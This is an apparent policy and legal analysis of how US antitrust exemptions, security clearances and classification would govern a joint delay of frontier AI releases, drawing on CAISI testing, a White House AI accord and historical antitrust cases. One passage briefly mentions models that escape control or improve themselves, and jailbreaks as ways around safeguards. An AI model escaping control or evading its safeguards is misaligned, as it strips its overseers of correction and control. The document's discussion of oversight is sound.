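CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI tests models for cyberattack skills and for help with biological and chemical weapons. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed that month to give it early access, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. CAISI, a civilian body, therefore already sees much of what supporters of a security certifier want an official to see.

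CAISI also brings in security agencies through Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a group it oversees. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes TRAINS as a multi-agency task force that will assess models before deployment. When the Commerce Department set up TRAINS in 2024, its members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA, and from the Energy Department and its laboratories, among others. Weapons scientists can therefore contribute to a test without their department deciding what happens next.

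The law lets a cleared civilian see almost everything a security certifier would see. The government grants clearances to individuals rather than departments, so anyone with the right clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know can read classified information. Senior Commerce officials do so when they set export controls. Cleared civilians can also read nuclear weapons data if they have a separate authorization, which an NSA analyst may also lack. The 2012 delegation also covers the Secretary of Commerce, so a civilian who can draw on CAISI's staff could sponsor a voluntary agreement today.

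The practical differences are larger, because the agency that holds a secret largely decides who needs to know it. An NSA director can ask analysts for the raw intelligence, question the people who collected it and order more collection overnight. A Commerce official would usually receive a finished report and might not know what it left out. Getting more information would take longer, which could matter in an emergency.

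Relations between the agencies have also been poor. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku's *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* reported that the administration was "sharply split" in May over giving intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a three-way fight between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials sympathetic to the industry. An agency that lost such a fight might be slow to send its best evidence to the winner. But this is a weak argument for making the intelligence agencies certifiers, because the president could order them to share their evidence.

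A certifier that relied on CAISI for evidence would depend on an office that the next Commerce Secretary could close, because Congress has not given it a permanent legal basis. One CAISI director left after four days in the job, reportedly under pressure from the White House. In June the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A 2024 national security memorandum had made CAISI's predecessor the labs' main contact in government and assigned classified cyber tests to the NSA and nuclear tests to the Energy Department. President Trump has since rescinded that memorandum, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

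That is a reason to put CAISI into statute, or to have the NSA and the Energy Department formally advise a civilian certifier, but it does not show that either agency should make the decision. A security certifier does have better evidence on cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, where speed and secret knowledge both matter. Its advantage is smaller for biological weapons and close to nothing for models that escape control or improve themselves.

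### How clearance rules decide who can join

If an agreement depends on classified findings, its participants may also need clearances, because a lab's managers would hesitate to give up months of sales over a danger they were not allowed to read about.

A company needs a facility clearance to keep classified information on its premises. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor the company and show that it needs access. The company must be organized under American law, its senior managers must obtain personal clearances, and it must appoint a security officer and follow detailed federal rules on storage, computers and reporting. A defense contractor already has the staff for this, but a startup with 40 employees may never have dealt with an agency willing to sponsor it.

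Personnel clearances are generally open only to US citizens. In rare cases, agencies can grant a foreign citizen limited access up to the Secret level, but not Top Secret. AI labs employ many foreign researchers, so the person who best understands why a model behaves dangerously may be unable to read the government's finding. A colleague with a clearance could read it but not discuss it with uncleared teammates. The lab might then agree to a badly designed test or threshold that its own experts would have warned against.

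Foreign ownership adds another barrier. An applicant must report any foreign holding of 5 percent or more, and the government asks whether a foreign owner could influence management or reach classified material. Several leading American labs have taken money from state-backed funds in the Persian Gulf or Singapore. A minority stake does not prevent a clearance, and a company can often address the government's concerns with a security agreement or by putting American citizens in charge of a separate board, though either takes time and legal fees. A foreign lab such as Canada's Cohere or France's Mistral would generally have to work through an American subsidiary, unless the two governments arranged otherwise.

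An agency can put especially sensitive information in a special access program, whose managers must approve each person individually, even someone with a Top Secret clearance. The Secretaries of War and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence can create such programs, but the Secretary of Commerce ordinarily cannot. If the reason for a joint delay were held in one of these programs, perhaps two or three people at each lab would know it, and the lab's board might have to approve the delay on their word.

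Open-weight developers are a harder case because they often depend on outside contributors, who would have no clearance and would get no explanation for a sudden delay. Many of the strongest open-weight models also come from China, whose labs could not join. Still, a developer can publish its models' weights and do classified work. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) lists Reflection, a startup that plans to publish its models' weights, among seven companies that have agreed to let the military use their models in classified systems. The others are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Anthropic's Claude was already in use in classified systems before these agreements.

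The companies on that list are the obvious members of a classified AI safety agreement, though permission to run a model on a classified system does not mean that everyone who builds the model has a clearance. A sponsor in a hurry could invite only the labs whose staff it can brief immediately, and so unintentionally fail Section 708's representation requirement.

The government can work around this. In 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank executives temporary clearances so that it could brief them on a wave of cyberattacks. It did not need to clear the banks as facilities, because the executives were briefed in government offices and took no classified material away. A sponsor could do the same for AI developers, and could put the agreement's terms and tests in an unclassified document that foreign staff could read. This would work well for a simple hold on release. Executive briefings would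 be of little use for joint testing, where engineers need to see exactly how a model succeeded at an attack.

### The White House Accord and its task force

An intelligence official already leads the government's AI task force, so the task force could easily be mistaken for a security certifier. It grew out of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI), which President Trump signed on September 29 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

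Five days later Trump announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, defense undersecretary Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. That deadline should fall in mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of models.

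*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates the companies accepted on December 3 for their promises. By December 31, each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards in place and should aim for its board committee to have met. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

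The task force has no known power over antitrust. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Neither the accord nor the task force has gone through the Section 708 procedure, which requires a competition finding from the Attorney General, who is not among the task force's four leaders. Clayton could become a certifier if the president gave the director express authority under Section 708, but chairing the task force does not grant that authority. Ferguson can shape the FTC's enforcement but cannot stop a private plaintiff from suing.

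The accord also commits the companies to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. Rivals can often set safety standards lawfully. But if the companies started discussing delays to their next models at one of these meetings, the presence of the Director of National Intelligence and the FTC chairman would not protect them under *Socony-Vacuum*.

The task force may still change who sees the evidence. Michael is building a system through which labs would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). If it works, a Department of War official will be among the first to hear about incidents that the labs themselves have mostly disclosed until now. But under the accord, the auditors' reports go to each company's board committee, so a certifier who wanted to read them would still have to ask the company.

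## What secrecy hides from the public, rivals and courts

A security certifier's best evidence is often classified, and officials may want to classify the agreement as well. Section 708 lets them keep almost all of an agreement's contents secret, but not its existence. Customers or rivals who know that an agreement exists can at least go to court, but the government may be able to keep the most important evidence out of the case.

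### What officials can withhold under Section 708

Meetings and records under Section 708 are open to the public by default. The exceptions in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* are broader for meetings than for records.

Officials can close a meeting on any of the ten grounds in the Government in the Sunshine Act, the federal open-meetings law of 1976. One ground is that early publicity would significantly frustrate something the agency plans to do. For documents, Section 708 refers to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records. FOIA has nine exemptions, and officials can use only these three to withhold a transcript or an agreement:

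- Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, such as nuclear weapons data.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information that the government obtained from a company.

An official who closed a meeting to avoid early publicity would therefore still have to release the transcript, except for passages covered by one of these exemptions. Until 1991, Congress let officials close meetings and withhold records only to protect classified information or information covered by another statute.

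Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act might hide more of an AI safety agreement than classification would. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that business information is confidential at least when a company keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A lab's test results for an unreleased model would usually qualify.

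| Record | Where it goes | Can officials keep it from the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a meeting to write an agreement | Federal Register, seven days before | No |
| Notice of a closed meeting to carry one out | Federal Register, within ten days of the meeting | No, but it can appear afterwards |
| Transcript of a meeting to write an agreement | Attorney General and FTC | Yes, under the three exemptions |
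| Text of the agreement | Attorney General, FTC and Congress | Yes, under the three exemptions |
| Sponsor's certification | No publication required until renewal | In practice, until renewal |
| Competition finding | Federal Register | No |

Officials could lawfully classify the whole text of an agreement to delay jointly if all of it met the legal test for classification. They could not withhold the competition finding, because Section 708 does not exempt it from publication and an agreement cannot take effect until the Attorney General publishes the finding. If the Attorney General kept it secret, the companies would have no antitrust defense for carrying out the agreement.

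But the finding need not reveal much. The notices for the tanker and nuclear fuel agreements mostly restated the legal test. For the 120-day hold, a notice might say only that the Attorney General had approved an agreement on AI security sponsored by the Department of War. Readers would not learn which labs had joined, what they were holding back or when they would stop. The Attorney General's reasons would probably be in an internal memo, which the Justice Department could try to withhold under the separate FOIA exemption for internal deliberations.

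Secrecy could hurt rivals more than customers. A startup close to the agreement's capability level would need to know that level to decide whether to join, or to tell whether its next model would be the only one of its kind on sale. If the level were classified, an open invitation to join would be of little use to a developer without cleared staff. The sponsor could brief such companies individually, but it would first have to identify them.

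### Review by the federal court in Washington

Anyone who is refused a record or shut out of a meeting can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The government has to justify the secrecy, and the judge decides the question afresh instead of asking only whether the official acted reasonably. The judge may read the withheld records in private and can order officials to release part of a document.

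In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), a dispute over records about an underground nuclear test, the Supreme Court held that FOIA did not allow judges to inspect classified documents to check whether they were properly classified. Congress gave judges that power under FOIA in 1974, and gave them much the same power when it created the Section 708 review in 1975.

Judges use the power cautiously. In FOIA cases they give substantial weight to sworn statements from security officials and rarely order the release of something an agency says is properly classified. A challenger would have a better chance with a document that mixed secret test results with ordinary business terms. Officials may not classify information to restrain competition, so a judge reading the text in private could ask why, for example, the end date of a release delay needed to be secret.

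Timing is a larger problem. Lawsuits over government records often take more than a year, and a 120-day hold would be over by then. A judge can act faster in an emergency, but officials can announce a closed meeting under an existing agreement after it has taken place, when it may be too late for a challenger to stop anything.

The judge also decides only whether officials may withhold the agreement, not whether the country needs it or whether a shorter delay would do. A judge who read the agreement and thought it far too broad would still have to uphold the secrecy if the classification was proper, and could not tell the challenger what was in it.

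### Secret notices under the Schiff-Banks bill

The Schiff-Banks bill would allow more secrecy than Section 708 does. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before starting a joint delay, but the U.S. Senate text requires officials to withhold the notice from the public "without discretion". The same rule covers any information derived from the notice that would reveal its substance. The bill does not require a published finding and sets no end date for the secrecy, so a joint delay could begin and end without customers knowing.

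Officials would have to withhold every notice, even if releasing it would do no harm. If someone sued for a copy under FOIA, the judge would have little to decide except whether the document was such a notice. The department could use the notice only to seek an injunction under the bill, so it apparently could not give the notice to the FTC or a state attorney general for a case of their own.

The wording closely follows the 2015 cybersecurity exemption, which lets companies share information about their own weaknesses and hackers' methods. Mandatory secrecy makes sense there, because companies that feared publicity would stop sharing. But a notice of a joint delay also describes a limit on what customers can buy. The sponsors could have kept the technical description of the danger secret while requiring the Justice Department to publish the companies' names and the dates of the delay.

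The notice might still come out in a lawsuit, because the companies have to prove that they qualify for the exemption, which presumably includes showing that they gave notice. But customers would have to find out about the delay before they could sue.

### The subscribers' suit

The private suit over an alleged AI slowdown shows how much plaintiffs depend on public information. On September 18, 2026, four paying AI subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in the federal district court for Northern California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their models more slowly. They want treble damages and an injunction for themselves and a proposed nationwide class of subscribers.

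*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the complaint treats Dario Amodei's September 12 essay as an offer and his rivals' responses as acceptance. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman wrote that he agreed on the need "to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward. The complaint also alleges that company representatives had met in a working group since July, and it cites OpenAI's policy chief, who said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

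Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs' complaint cites no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes, and does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Even for the private meetings, it relies on executives' public statements and press reports.

The plaintiffs say they are paying the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition, but they concede that the effect has not yet shown up in products, because models take months to develop. Another weakness in their claim is that executives who publicly endorse the same idea have not necessarily promised each other anything, and Altman committed OpenAI only to the first step of Amodei's plan, on access for outside evaluators.

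According to Levine, the plaintiffs had served all four companies by October 3, and none had responded. Responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the first case conference is scheduled for December 23. No later report on the case is known. The court had not certified a class or ruled on any of the allegations.

The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or an agency for an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objected to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. Public certification would partly meet that objection. But if the terms were classified, subscribers would know little more about the agreement than about a private one.

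### Suing over a classified agreement

Suppose the four labs in the 120-day example had a classified agreement under Section 708, and a group of subscribers sued. The executives would have posted nothing about the agreement, so the subscribers might notice only that four expected models were late. That would not be enough to start a case, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that an antitrust complaint must include facts that suggest an agreement, beyond the fact that competitors behaved alike.

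The published competition finding would help the subscribers by confirming that an agreement existed. They would still have to connect the agreement to the late models. A leak might reveal the connection, or a lab might tell a business customer why its order was late.

The labs would then have to prove each element of their defense, including that the delay was within the approved terms and that an official had actively supervised it. The most important evidence would be the classified text and the meeting records.

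At this point the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, its power to keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security. The modern rules come from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash sought the Air Force's accident report. The Supreme Court held that the privilege belongs to the government, so a private company can neither claim nor waive it. The head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter before making the claim. The judge decides whether disclosure poses a reasonable danger, but should not insist on reading the document if the danger is clear without it.

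No judge in *Reynolds* read the accident report. After the Air Force declassified it, the families found that it described maintenance failures but gave no details of the secret equipment on board. They accused the government of misleading the Court. A federal appeals court rejected that accusation in 2005, reasoning that even ordinary details about the aircraft might have been sensitive in the early Cold War. Even so, the case is a good reason for judges to read the evidence when they can.

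Since 2009, Justice Department policy has required the Attorney General to approve any use of the privilege in court. The official who found that the agreement met the competition test would therefore also help decide whether the subscribers could see the evidence for that finding.

A successful claim removes the evidence from the case, and the outcome then depends on which side needed it. The subscribers would lose if they could not prove without it that the labs had agreed to a delay. If they could prove the agreement from public sources, the labs would be unable to show the court the text that authorized the delay.

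The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the court hearing *Buist*, said in *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010) that a judge should dismiss a suit when the privilege deprives the defendant of a valid defense. Five men said the CIA had flown them to places where they were tortured, and sued a private company that allegedly planned the flights. The government joined the case to claim the privilege. The court voted 6 to 5 to dismiss the suit because the company could not defend itself without a serious risk of revealing secrets. A judge following that decision would probably dismiss the subscribers' suit if the secret text supported the labs.

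The labs could not be sure of that result, because Section 708 puts the burden of proof on them and has no rule for secret evidence. If secrecy kept a lab from proving its defense, a judge might reject it. The lab would then owe treble damages for a delay that the government had requested and approved. The labs therefore have their own reasons to want the main terms made public.

The government would be less able to rely on secrecy in a criminal case. In *Reynolds*, the Supreme Court noted that prosecutors cannot charge someone and then withhold evidence that might be important to the defense. They would have to drop the charge or find a substitute for the secret evidence.

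### What happened to the A-12

The A-12 was a stealth attack plane that the US Navy wanted for its aircraft carriers. In 1988 the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a fixed-price contract worth $4.8 billion to develop it. The A-12 was a special access program, so its managers controlled who could see its records.

In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress, after a review of major aircraft programs, that the department should go ahead with the A-12. Within weeks the contractors admitted they would miss the first-flight date and go well over the contract price. Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, investigated and found that program officials already had cost data pointing to serious trouble but had not passed on clear warnings. Cheney canceled the program in January 1991.

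The access rules probably made this failure worse, because fewer independent cost analysts and auditors could see the figures and Congress depended on what the department told it. But Beach also blamed an "abiding cultural problem" that discouraged officials from reporting bad news, and the Pentagon has had large overruns on much less secret programs. The A-12 is reasonable evidence that restricted access weakens oversight, but it doesn't show by how much. An AI safety agreement in a special access program would have the same weakness if the only people who could question the sponsor's evidence worked for the sponsor.

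The lawsuit over the canceled contract became the leading case on what a court should do when secrets prevent it from judging a defense. The government demanded back about $1.35 billion. The contractors said they fell behind because the government had not shared what it knew about building stealth aircraft. To test that defense, a court would have had to examine some of the military's most closely held secrets.

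In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously left the parties where they were when they filed suit. The government could not recover the $1.35 billion, and the contractors could not collect the $1.2 billion they wanted. The parties settled in 2014, 23 years after the cancellation, when the contractors agreed to provide aircraft and credits worth about $400 million.

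If a court left the parties where they were in an antitrust case, chatbot subscribers would get nothing. But the decision does not settle such a case, because the Court was using its authority over government contracts and called its ruling narrow. It also reasoned that both sides had accepted the risk that secrecy would prevent a court from resolving their dispute. That is fair to defense contractors, who know what kind of work they are taking on, but subscribers have accepted no such risk.

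### The case for secrecy

Publishing the full terms of an agreement could create the danger that the agreement is meant to prevent. If the Department of War announced that new models could break into one type of grid control system, hackers would know which systems to attack before the operators had repaired them, and foreign governments would know which labs were worth stealing from. Ordinary software flaws pose the same problem, and researchers commonly give companies about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. On this view, a secret hold of 120 days is not very different from normal practice.

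Secrecy about commercial information can also protect competition. If the labs' test results were public, each lab would know how good its rivals' unreleased models were and could relax if it was ahead.

It is hard to hide that an activity has suddenly stopped. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. If four AI labs all delayed their models in the same month, foreign intelligence agencies would probably guess that the labs had found something dangerous. Classifying the fact of the delay might then keep customers from learning about it without deceiving an adversary for long.

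The need for secrecy also fades quickly in AI. Once operators have repaired their systems, or anyone can download a model with the same capability, little is left to protect. The case for secrecy is strongest for how a model carries out an attack, which systems are vulnerable and how the government learned about foreign hackers' plans. It is much weaker for the names of the companies, the kind of restriction and the dates.

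### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to publish an unclassified agreement and put the sensitive details in a classified annex, as Congress routinely does with intelligence budgets. The public text of the 120-day hold could include the names of the four labs, their commitment not to release models that score above a certain level on a government cyber test, and the end date. The test, the scores and the intelligence would go in the annex. Naming the type of danger would reveal little, since the June 2026 executive order on testing models for cyber skills is public.

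The annex should contain reasons and technical definitions, but no additional duties for the companies. Otherwise a sponsor could publish a mild agreement and put a much stricter one in the annex. Someone outside the sponsoring agency would also need to check that the public version was fair. Judges already make a similar check in criminal cases. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, the government can offer an unclassified summary in place of secret evidence, but only if the summary leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defense. Congress has not passed an equivalent for civil suits.

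A public text would also help politically, because an exemption with secret terms would be harder to defend. Senator Josh Hawley has already said that "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law, AP reported.

Giving opposing counsel security clearances would help most once a suit had begun. Lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay have read classified evidence in a secure room on condition that they did not discuss it with their clients. Courts often impose a milder version of this restriction in antitrust cases, where they let lawyers see a rival's trade secrets that their clients may not see. If the subscribers' lawyers could read the agreement, they could argue that the delay went beyond its terms, but they could not fully explain to their clients why they recommended a settlement.

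In ordinary civil cases, judges generally cannot make the government give a lawyer access to classified information. The executive branch decides who gets a clearance and who needs to know a secret, so Congress would have to guarantee access in the statute. Congress would also have to state clearly that this procedure replaces the state secrets privilege. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a surveillance law allowing judges to review secret evidence in private had not displaced the privilege, partly because the law did not mention it.

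Congress already receives each Section 708 agreement and an annual report from the sponsor. A classified agreement would probably go to the armed services or intelligence committees, whose members know the dangers but rarely deal with competition. The judiciary committees, which oversee antitrust law, should receive the same text and have cleared staff who can read it. Lawmakers still could not tell the public what they had found, and they cannot compensate anyone for an unlawful agreement. The A-12 also shows that a briefing is of little use when the department leaves out the bad news.

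An inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal agency, is a useful extra check but a poor substitute for a court. The inspector general can examine the original files to check whether the test result existed when the official signed the certification, and whether anyone supervised the labs. But the Secretary of War can block an investigation that touches on sensitive intelligence or military plans, though Congress must then receive an explanation. The president can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

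Automatic declassification would let the public judge an agreement after the danger had passed. The existing rules are far too slow for AI, because an official who cannot set an earlier date normally classifies a record for ten years and can choose a period of up to 25 years. A statute could declassify the full text of an AI agreement six months after it ended, unless the sponsor persuaded a judge that a particular passage was still dangerous.

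The publication date also affects damages. Customers ordinarily have four years to bring a private antitrust suit, so under a ten-year rule they might first read the agreement six years after the deadline. Courts sometimes extend the deadline when defendants have concealed their conduct, but the labs could answer that the government had announced the agreement in the Federal Register at the start. Congress could avoid that argument by starting the four years on the day the government publishes the terms.

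## Who judges the harm to competition

The competition review before approval matters more when customers and courts may never see the evidence for a joint delay. Section 708 gives that review to the Attorney General. For AI safety agreements, Congress could keep this arrangement, let a security agency decide alone, or limit the agency to advising. The choice depends on what the review involves and on what has happened when security and antitrust officials disagreed.

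### What a reviewer has to find out

The FTC's staff asked the usual questions in 2006, when Boeing and Lockheed Martin, the only two companies that launched the government's heavier satellites, planned to combine their rocket businesses in a joint venture called United Launch Alliance (ULA). *Proposed Joint Venture Between The Boeing Company and Lockheed Martin Corporation* (Moiseyev, 2006) explains the staff's analysis to a Pentagon lawyer. To define the market, the staff asked what else could put those satellites into orbit, and found no alternative. They asked whether a new company could make a difference within two years, how the venture would affect prices and innovation, and whether any savings would reach the government. They also considered whether Boeing and Lockheed could pass a rival satellite maker's secrets to their own satellite businesses.

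A joint delay by AI labs raises similar questions. The table applies them to the 120-day hold on models with dangerous cyberattack skills.

| Question | What it means for the hold | Can a security agency answer it with its present staff? |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Which other models customers would accept | Only for products the government buys |
| Price, quality and innovation | What customers lose by waiting, and whether the labs slow their research | Mostly not, though its testers can compare models |
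| Business secrets | What each lab learns about its rivals' products | In part |
| Excluded rivals | Whether the capability level or the tests put other developers at a disadvantage | The technical side only |
| Less restrictive alternatives | Whether a shorter or narrower hold would work | The security side only |

Defining the market requires evidence about customers. A reviewer imagines that one company controls all the delayed models and raises their price slightly, often by 5 percent. If enough customers would switch to older models to make the increase unprofitable, the older models belong in the same market and the delay does less harm to competition.

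Most of the harm would probably be to quality. Subscription prices might stay the same during the hold while customers waited for a better model. The labs might also slow their work on later models, because none would fear that a rival was about to pull ahead. Antitrust economists estimate such losses in merger cases, though less confidently than they estimate price changes.

In an ordinary antitrust review, a new competitor counts in an agreement's favor because it limits the harm to customers. If a fifth developer could release a comparable model after two months, customers would lose less from the hold, but attackers could use that model too. Evidence of such a competitor would make the agreement look both less harmful to competition and less useful for safety, so the people judging competition and the people judging the danger need to share it.

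The Department of War is better equipped to judge harm to competition than an intelligence agency. It has contract auditors, cost analysts and an office that reviews mergers between its suppliers. But these people know what a missile should cost, which is little help in estimating what a small software company loses when a better coding model arrives four months late. Intelligence agencies employ economists mainly to study foreign countries. An NSA analyst would know how to keep a test report from leaking, but might not realize that rivals can work out from the test date when the model will ship. Either agency could hire antitrust economists, but the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission already have many.

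### The oil cartel and the Iranian consortium

*How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?*, a 2020 paper by Cullen O'Keefe, surveys the American antitrust cases in which national security played a substantial part. O'Keefe was then a policy researcher at OpenAI, which had an interest in the subject. One of the longest cases concerned five American and two European oil companies that had been dividing markets and fixing prices since the 1920s.

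Security officials first tried to keep secret an FTC report on the cartel, because they thought publishing it would help Soviet propaganda. After it leaked, they urged President Truman not to prosecute. But the cartel was also costing the military money. The Navy was paying Aramco, the American companies' venture in Saudi Arabia, more for oil than France and Uruguay were. In June 1952 Truman ordered a criminal investigation.

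The outcome changed because the State Department wanted the big oil companies to form a consortium that would bring Iranian oil back to the market, and it was awkward to ask for their help while prosecuting them. Truman reduced the criminal case to a civil one. Under President Eisenhower, the companies insisted on antitrust immunity for producing oil in Iran. The Justice Department agreed, although its power to grant immunity outside the Defense Production Act was doubtful. The Antitrust Division then dropped its allegations about production and refining. It eventually settled with three of the American companies and gave up its case against the other two in 1968. According to O'Keefe, security concerns were the main reason for the settlements, and the companies kept their hold on Middle Eastern oil.

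The security agencies got most of what they wanted, and their purpose was probably real, since the United States did want Iranian oil flowing again. But officials focused on Iran and the Soviet Union had no particular reason to ask whether the companies could cooperate in Iran without also coordinating prices elsewhere.

### AT&T in 1956 and 1982

AT&T owned the country's long-distance network, most of its local telephone companies, and Western Electric, which made the equipment. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to make AT&T sell Western Electric, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*. The Defense Department opposed a breakup. After Eisenhower took office, Justice Department officials suggested to AT&T in private meetings that they would drop the demand for a sale, according to History of Computer Communications, an online history of the industry.

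The Justice Department and AT&T settled in 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its patents and stay out of the computer business. Defense considerations were at least part of the reason, as Judge Harold Greene later noted in *United States v. American Telephone and Telegraph*. The Federal Communications Commission also contributed by telling the Justice Department that a sale of Western Electric was unnecessary. The settlement embarrassed the Antitrust Division, which faced critical hearings in Congress. The Justice Department sued again in 1974, partly because the first case had changed so little.

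The Defense Department failed to stop the government's antitrust suit against AT&T. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told senators that AT&T's network was "the most important communication net we have" for strategic weapons, and urged the Attorney General to drop the suit. A task force that included Defense and Commerce but not Justice recommended the same to President Reagan. AT&T's lawyers put a Defense Department study into evidence, but its technical sections relied on data from AT&T. Judge Harold Greene wrote that he would have had little hesitation in refusing to treat the study as an admission by the government if it had contained only those sections, but the rest gave the department's own long-held opinion.

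William Baxter, the head of the Antitrust Division, refused to drop the AT&T case and promised to "litigate it to the eyeballs" (Time, *The Justice Department ends its antitrust cases with AT&T and IBM*). He was free to do so partly because his two superiors had recused themselves over conflicts of interest (History of Computer Communications, *The AT&T Settlement*). O'Keefe says Reagan sided with the Justice Department, while the Federal Judicial Center says the decision was left to Baxter.

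AT&T agreed in January 1982 to give up its local companies, which became independent two years later. Long-distance competition grew, but local rates rose and customers reported less satisfaction with their service. The breakup is not known to have crippled military communications. The settlement addressed that concern by requiring the local companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. Antitrust reviewers look for solutions like this, which address a security concern with less harm to competition than dropping the case would have caused.

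### United Launch Alliance

In the ULA case, the Department of Defense (2006) acknowledged in an August 2006 letter to the FTC that, on the most negative view, the venture would "almost certainly have an adverse effect on competition", including higher prices and less innovation. It also found the promised savings too small to justify that harm. But there were too few launches to keep two separate teams practiced, and the department thought a single team would make fewer mistakes. A failed launch could destroy a satellite that cost many times more than the rocket, and recovering from a failure had taken seven months on average. The department concluded that the security benefits "clearly outweigh the loss of competition".

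The FTC's commissioners approved the venture 5–0 that October, one of them "reluctantly". Their order dealt only with side effects. ULA had to treat all makers of government satellites equally, its parent companies had to consider other launch companies fairly, and all three had to protect rivals' secrets. The FTC did not try to replace the lost competition between Boeing and Lockheed, because the Pentagon had decided that the security benefits were worth more. SpaceX, which had not yet reached orbit, objected in its *Comments of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2006) that the venture would end any chance of competition.

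The Pentagon's prediction about reliability came true. William Kovacic's *Competition Policy Retrospective* reports that ULA had made 140 launches without a failure by July 2020. Kovacic was one of the commissioners who approved the venture, and he says he is not a neutral observer. He also gives a reason to doubt that the venture caused this record. The Boeing and Lockheed teams stayed largely separate for years inside the new company, so they might have been just as reliable without it.

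The FTC staff's prediction about prices also held up. Between 2006 and 2013 the Pentagon bought these launches only from ULA and had little insight into their cost, according to GAO. In 2010 Pentagon officials predicted that costs would rise at an unsustainable rate. GAO (2014) found that the Pentagon may have known too little to negotiate fair prices, although the Pentagon had assured the FTC in 2006 that it would obtain the cost data it needed. SpaceX broke ULA's monopoly on military launches in 2016, which few people could have counted on in 2006, and ULA cut the price of its main rocket by about a third.

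### What O'Keefe concluded

O'Keefe's survey covers eleven cases over about a century, though several are periods or policies rather than single cases. Security and economic considerations conflicted in seven of them. Security considerations generally prevailed in the four conflicts dated between 1940 and 1972, and economic considerations prevailed in two of the three later ones. The president took part in five of the seven. O'Keefe concludes that economic considerations have become more influential over time and that anyone who wants to override them for security reasons should not expect it to be easy.

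The first half of that conclusion rests on very few cases. One of the two later victories for economics was the AT&T breakup. The other was a 2015 dispute in which the Pentagon wanted stricter control of mergers than the antitrust agencies did, so the antitrust agencies' victory did not protect competition from a security agency. The survey also leaves out ULA, which would split the later cases evenly, two each. According to an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2025), intelligence agencies urged the Justice Department to support Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks so that an American company could compete with China's Huawei. The Justice Department had sued to stop the purchase but settled in June 2025, shortly before trial. It is unclear how much the intelligence agencies' advice mattered, and they are not known to have published their reasons, as the Pentagon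 did for ULA.

O'Keefe found that when a security agency and the Justice Department cannot agree, the dispute usually reaches the White House, whatever the formal procedure.

### How the Pentagon reviews defense mergers

Companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust agencies and ordinarily wait 30 days, or longer if the reviewing agency asks for more information. To stop the merger, the agency must persuade a federal judge. While the agency reviews a merger of defense suppliers, the Pentagon collects the views of its program managers and contracting officials and tries to give the agency a single position.

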